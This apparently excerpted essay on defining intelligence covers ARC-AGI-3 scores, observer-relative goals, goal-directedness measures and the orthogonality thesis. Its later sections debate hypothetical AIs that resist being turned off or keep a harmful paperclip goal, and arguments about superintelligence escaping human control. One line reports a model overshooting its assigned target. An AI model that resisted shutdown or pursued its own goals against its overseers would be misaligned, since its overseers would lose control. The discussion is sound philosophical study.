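The previous year's winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24.03%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a $50 computing limit for contest entries to attempt 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle, so the gains on these tests don't come only from spending more.

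### Efficient in what?

ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, and the human baseline for each level is the median number used by people who completed it. When GPT-6 Astra could store its reasoning, it used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged about half as many per level. Once a leading model had worked out how a game operated, it generally needed no more moves than a person. ARC Prize had expected people to still use fewer moves even once AI systems could finish the games.

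By other standards, people were still far more efficient. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they tried, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for almost 1,500 attempts. The energy a tester's brain used on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. Astra was therefore better than people at learning from few moves but much worse at learning on little energy, so which was more efficient depends on the resource being measured.

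The number of moves doesn't account for what a player learned before the test. The games are designed to limit the influence of such knowledge by requiring only basic notions and no language. Still, Astra had been trained on far more text than anyone could read, and the human players had spent years handling objects and probably playing games. The test measures how quickly each learned a new game given that background, not how efficiently they acquired it.

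Scores also depend on what counts as part of the system being tested. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The alternative set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. At the same level of effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 98.6% with the alternative. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's top score depended on proprietary software that other developers can't use.

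That is a good reason to use the standard set-up when comparing models from different companies, but a weaker reason to discount the higher score, because people also remember their earlier reasoning during a game. If the agent is everything that receives observations and selects actions, it includes the memory, and the two scores are correct for different agents.

Astra's methods fit the decision reading closely. It wrote short notes on where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make in what order. In a separate trial where it could run its own code, it wrote one program to find its way through a maze, another to model moving guards, and a third to check its predictions against what happened. The score rewards only finishing in few moves, but since every exploratory move counts against the player, a model that predicts the results of moves is an obvious way to save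 them.

ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence. The games are small and predictable, and each has a fixed goal. A player has to discover that goal, but never has to decide whether it is worth pursuing.

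## Where goals come from

The people and AI systems that play ARC-AGI-3 don't decide what counts as winning, and neither do the agents in most definitions of intelligence. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the goal is a reward that comes from the environment. Expected utility theory applies to any consistent utilities an agent has. A common objection is that such definitions leave out figuring out what to aim for, which is much of what intelligent people do.

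To judge the objection, we need to separate several things people mean when they say that someone has a goal. If a student's parents tell them to become a doctor, that is an *assigned* goal. If a neighbour sees the student carrying chemistry books and concludes that the student wants to be a chemist, that is an *attributed* goal. If the student decides, after a year of thought, to run a clinic in their home town, that is a *self-formed* goal.

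### Goals in the eye of an observer

In an interview with AIhub, Sutton says that a general ability to maximise reward is "almost by definition" intelligence, so an intelligent agent must have a goal. Sutton also follows Dennett in holding that goals depend on the observer, so in Matuschak's notes the thermostat has a goal from the resident's point of view but not from the technician's.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agency as a whole. Before deciding whether something is an agent, an observer has to choose where it ends and its environment begins, what counts as causing its own actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Without such choices, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has the goal of doing so, and a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour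 is also perfect for a system that values every outcome equally.

This is a serious problem for the success reading, because everything would count as intelligent, including the stone that scored 10 bits for stopping where it did.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, an observer who assumes it seeks cheese somewhat unreliably gets an average logarithmic score of −0.50. An observer who assumes random movement gets −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores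 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the measure shows how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese, a mouse looking for some behaves like one wandering about. If two mice are competing, one may walk away from the cheese to mislead the other, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. Their main objection is that behaviour doesn't show how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger.

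They also doubt that looking inside a system would help, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal processes. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, but another program did no better than chance at telling from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is weak evidence about goals, since each task was just to sort points into two groups. It is also limited as a criticism of the method in Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which used networks' activity, not their weights.

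The best reply is that goals are relative to a description but are not a matter of taste. Speed is also relative, yet two people who measure a car's speed relative to the road will get the same number. Likewise, observers who agree on how to describe a mouse and its surroundings, and on a list of possible goals, will get the same score for each goal.

Observers can also separate goals that fit equally well by changing the circumstances. Suppose the mouse chooses between yellow cheese and white wax in half the trials, and between white cheese and yellow wax in the other half. If it always picks the cheese, "it wants cheese" still scores 0.69, but "it wants something yellow" scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard could answer that some finer distinction will always remain untested, but that is true of every scientific hypothesis. They also accept that such measures can be useful if users are open about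 the assumptions.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object that observer-relative accounts make agency a property of the observer's perspective. They propose classifying systems by how they process information. Some systems only react, some have a memory but follow fixed rules, and some change their own rules through their activity. Only the last group could be agents. But the paper puts classical on/off thermostats in the first group and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch on and off, in the second. The difference may be that some thermostats switch on at one temperature and off at another, so their behavior depends on their previous state. Even so, someone has to decide how to describe a thermostat before classifying it.

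A goal attributed to a system is good enough for a definition of intelligence if it predicts what the system will do in new circumstances, but not if an observer makes it up afterwards to fit the behaviour.

### Goals that somebody else sets

When a system's goal is assigned, the assessor at least knows what the system is supposed to achieve. Chai and Railton (2025) note in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still set most of AI agents' goals. A passenger gives a driverless car its destination, and an engineer gives a coding agent its task. The agent then forms its own sub-goals and plans.

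Chai and Railton don't think agency has to work this way, because humans and other natural agents also form and change their end goals. They explain this by the flexibility it gives. Built-in responses take less thought and work well in recurring situations, but the more an agent relies on them, the less it can adapt when its circumstances change.

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that machines work towards goals that people give them, whereas an organism's first task is to maintain itself. Hossaini also argues that intelligence does not by itself motivate behaviour, so making a machine more intelligent would not give it goals of its own.

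An assigned goal may also differ from the goal an observer would attribute to the system. GPT-4o mini, for example, pushed a quantity far above its assigned target. Its score on that target showed that it had failed, but not whether it was pursuing a different goal.

### Finding the problem

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, argue that assigning a goal skips the most general part of intelligence. They criticise Legg and Hutter's definition for starting with an agent, an environment and a goal already in place. A newborn baby, by contrast, has to learn where its body ends and that the world contains separate objects before it can want a particular one. In their view, general intelligence "never starts with solving a problem but much earlier", when the problem itself takes shape.

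An agent can act intelligently only if some outcomes matter more to it than others. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that it would be absurd to avoid fixed goals by giving an agent a universal goal that includes every other, because anything the agent did to achieve one part of that goal would set back another. For example, an agent that wanted every possible result of a chess game would have no reason to prefer any move.

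Weinbaum and Veitas call their alternative *open-ended intelligence*, meaning the process by which agents, their surroundings and their problems form together. In one of their examples, two people disagree about something they have to do jointly, and at first they may not understand each other's terms. As they settle some points, they build a position that both will later support and that nobody could have deduced from where they started. Weinbaum and Veitas consider evolution the most significant example, because organisms are solutions to problems that nobody had stated.

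Weinbaum and Veitas are right that finding a problem can be harder than solving it. A student may spend years wondering what to do with their life, and then find that getting into medical school mostly takes work. But open-ended intelligence does badly as a definition by Carnap's criteria. It attributes limited intelligence to galaxies and rivers, which is far from ordinary use, and Weinbaum and Veitas themselves say that the concept "can never be spoken of clearly".

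Weinbaum and Veitas also claim that the standard definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents. This is too strong, because Legg and Hutter's sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including opponents that learn. But it does leave out goals that form during the interaction. Weinbaum and Veitas offer their concept as a complement to the standard one, and it works better in that role than as a replacement.

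### Is there always a more general goal?

A defender of the standard definition could say that forming a goal is a way of pursuing a more general one. Perhaps the student wanted useful and interesting work all along and chose medicine as a way to get it.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, applies this argument to an imaginary AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked why such an AI couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that an AI that switched would never have had the paperclip goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, by some measure, and then to pursue that.

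Whether this works depends on what changed. Suppose the student scores careers for usefulness and interest, and averages the two.

| Career | Usefulness | Interest | Average with equal weights | Average if interest counts four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Law | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

With equal weights, the student chooses medicine. If the first year is so dull that they lower medicine's score for interest to 0.3, its average falls to 0.60 and they switch to law. Their forecast has changed, but their general goal is the same. They would also switch to law if medicine proved as interesting as they expected but, over the year, they came to care four times as much about interest as about usefulness. In that case, their general goal would have changed.

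You could tell the two cases apart by convincing the student that the rest of the course will be as interesting as they first hoped. They will go back to medicine if only the forecast had changed, but stick with law if the weights had changed.

A more general goal could still explain the new weights, but only if someone who knew that goal could have predicted the change. "Care about whatever my experiences lead me to care about" fails this test because it fits any change. Many changes of goal can be explained by a general goal that passes, but it would be surprising if all of them could.

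### Any goal with any intelligence

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. This should be true if intelligence is only a means to goals. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, nearly every point represents a possible agent, including a highly intelligent one whose only goal is to count grains of sand. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, illustrate the idea with chess computers, which differ in strength but all have the same goal. They take the "almost" to exclude paradoxical cases, such as the goal of becoming less intelligent.

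Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or finding means to an end. With that definition, his orthogonality thesis is hard to deny. The formula for expected utility has separate terms for probabilities and utilities, so reversing every utility would make a walker who is skilled at staying dry equally skilled at getting wet.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and a possible combination may still be very unlikely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts Bostrom's arguments that an artificial mind need not share human motives such as loyalty to a group or concern for reputation. It objects that these arguments show only that a hostile AI is possible, while people treat the thesis as if it made one likely.

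### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental reasoning, but think a standard argument about the dangers of AI also needs a broader sense of intelligence. Its premises are the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its conclusion is that superintelligent AI could end humanity.

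They argue that "intelligent" in the first premise means *general intelligence*, the kind humans have but more of it. Humans can reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and revise them. In the second premise, it means *instrumental intelligence*, which finds ways to reach a goal without questioning it. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

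Müller and Cannon don't think that using one meaning throughout would fix the argument. An AI with general intelligence could reflect on a terrible goal and give it up. An AI with only instrumental intelligence might be superb at the board game Go, but it is unclear how it would become a danger to anyone. It would first have to consider things outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. But if it can realise that, they see no reason why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

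They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who looks for good ways to follow orders, and general intelligence to a commander who keeps redefining the problem and may lose a battle to win the war. The comparison supports them less than they think, because the battle was only an instrumental goal, which the commander gives up for the sake of the war. A commander who asked whether the war was worth winning would be a better example of general intelligence.

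### Able to reflect, with no reason to change

Häggström replies that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but would rarely have a reason to change it, because it would judge any new goal by its present one. If keeping its goal would lead to a billion paperclips and switching to a goal about ecosystems would lead to a thousand, the paperclip AI would keep its goal. It might understand human ethics better than any philosopher and still not treat ethics as a reason to do anything.

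The exceptions follow the same logic. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip AI and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the paperclip AI refuses, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip AI agrees because changing its goal leads to more paperclips.

This is a good defence of orthogonality as a possibility, since it describes an agent that can reflect and still keeps a bizarre goal. But it relies on the assumption that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which Häggström admits is somewhat circular. The defence would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. Häggström doubts that all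 three are true but doesn't rule it out. There are also intermediate positions, in which reflection would lead agents with different starting goals to one of a limited number of final goals.

The defence also applies less well to agents that aren't sure what they want. Häggström suggests that people's willingness to revise their goals may be a symptom of confusion about them, not a sign of greater intelligence. Perhaps so, but someone who is confused about their goals has a good reason to reflect on them, because they may learn something.

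### Is wisdom part of intelligence?

A person who spent a lifetime counting grains of sand with great ingenuity would still seem to lack what most people would call wisdom.

The decision reading already covers some of what we call wisdom. A parent who wants a close family but works every weekend is deciding badly by their own standard, because they haven't noticed that two of their goals conflict. Someone who spends ten years pursuing a job they could have foreseen hating is also deciding badly, because they predicted their own future preferences poorly.

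But the sand-counter may have no conflicting goals and no regrets. Calling this person unwise then means judging the goal itself not worth pursuing, which requires a standard other than the person's own. A monk, for example, might give up a career and a family for forty years of silent prayer. A believer and an atheist could agree about everything the monk can predict and do, and still disagree about whether he lives wisely. If wisdom were part of intelligence, they would have to disagree about his intelligence too, and the definition would lose much of its exactness. People also distinguish intelligence from wisdom in ordinary speech, as when they call a swindler clever.

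Guan's *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?* argues that adaptable motivations are central to intelligence, because agents often perform well without being intelligent. A student can solve a maths problem by blindly following a procedure, and a homeowner can get rich because local house prices rise. But the range reading already accounts for both cases, since the student will fail when the problem changes and the homeowner was just lucky. Neither example shows that an intelligent agent must be able to change its goals.

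A reasonable compromise is to count examining goals as part of intelligence, but not choosing good ones. Chai and Railton list self-reflection among the capacities of more sophisticated agents. An assessor could test for it by asking an agent to find conflicts among its goals or to give the best argument against one of them. The sand-counter might do this very well and still go back to counting. We could then describe that person as intelligent but unwise, which is a useful distinction.

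### Examples instead of goals

Another approach doesn't use goals and defines intelligence as doing the same thing in new situations as in past examples of right action. Judges in common-law countries do something similar when they decide a new case by following earlier ones.

In the formal version, A is a record of right actions and B is a possible continuation of it:

P(B is right, given A) = P(B comes next, given A)

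The second probability comes from an ideal predictor like AIXI's, which favours simple explanations. If a walker took an umbrella on 90 of 100 recorded mornings with a dark sky, taking it on the next such morning has roughly a 90% chance of being right. This estimate doesn't require working out how much the walker minds getting wet.

The main advantage of learning goals from examples is that people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define it. An agent that learned from the records of ordinary paperclip factories would find nothing resembling the seizure of all the world's steel. This approach also offers an answer to the dark-room problem. Animals that stayed in the dark and starved left no descendants, so the examples that living animals inherit come from animals that left the dark.

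However, something has to determine which actions belong in the record. If the walker simply forgot the umbrella on the other ten mornings, the method gives forgetting it a 10% chance of being right. If actions are selected because they aided survival, the record will include every theft and murder that helped someone's ancestors to survive. Explaining where goals come from therefore requires explaining where the examples come from.

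The examples also don't determine what counts as doing the same thing. If someone changes "abc" to "abd", doing the same to "ijk" could mean advancing the last letter by one, which gives "ijl", or replacing it with "d", which gives "ijd". The cheese and the yellow wax raised the same problem. Preferring the simpler rule helps only after someone has chosen a language for measuring simplicity.

Giving up goals also makes it hard to discover that the examples were wrong. An eighteenth-century apprentice who learned from the most respected physicians would have bled patients with a fever. Someone whose goal was for the patients to recover could have counted the deaths and given up the practice. A defender of the approach could add examples of doctors who changed their methods, but would need to know what the methods were for in order to pick the right doctors.
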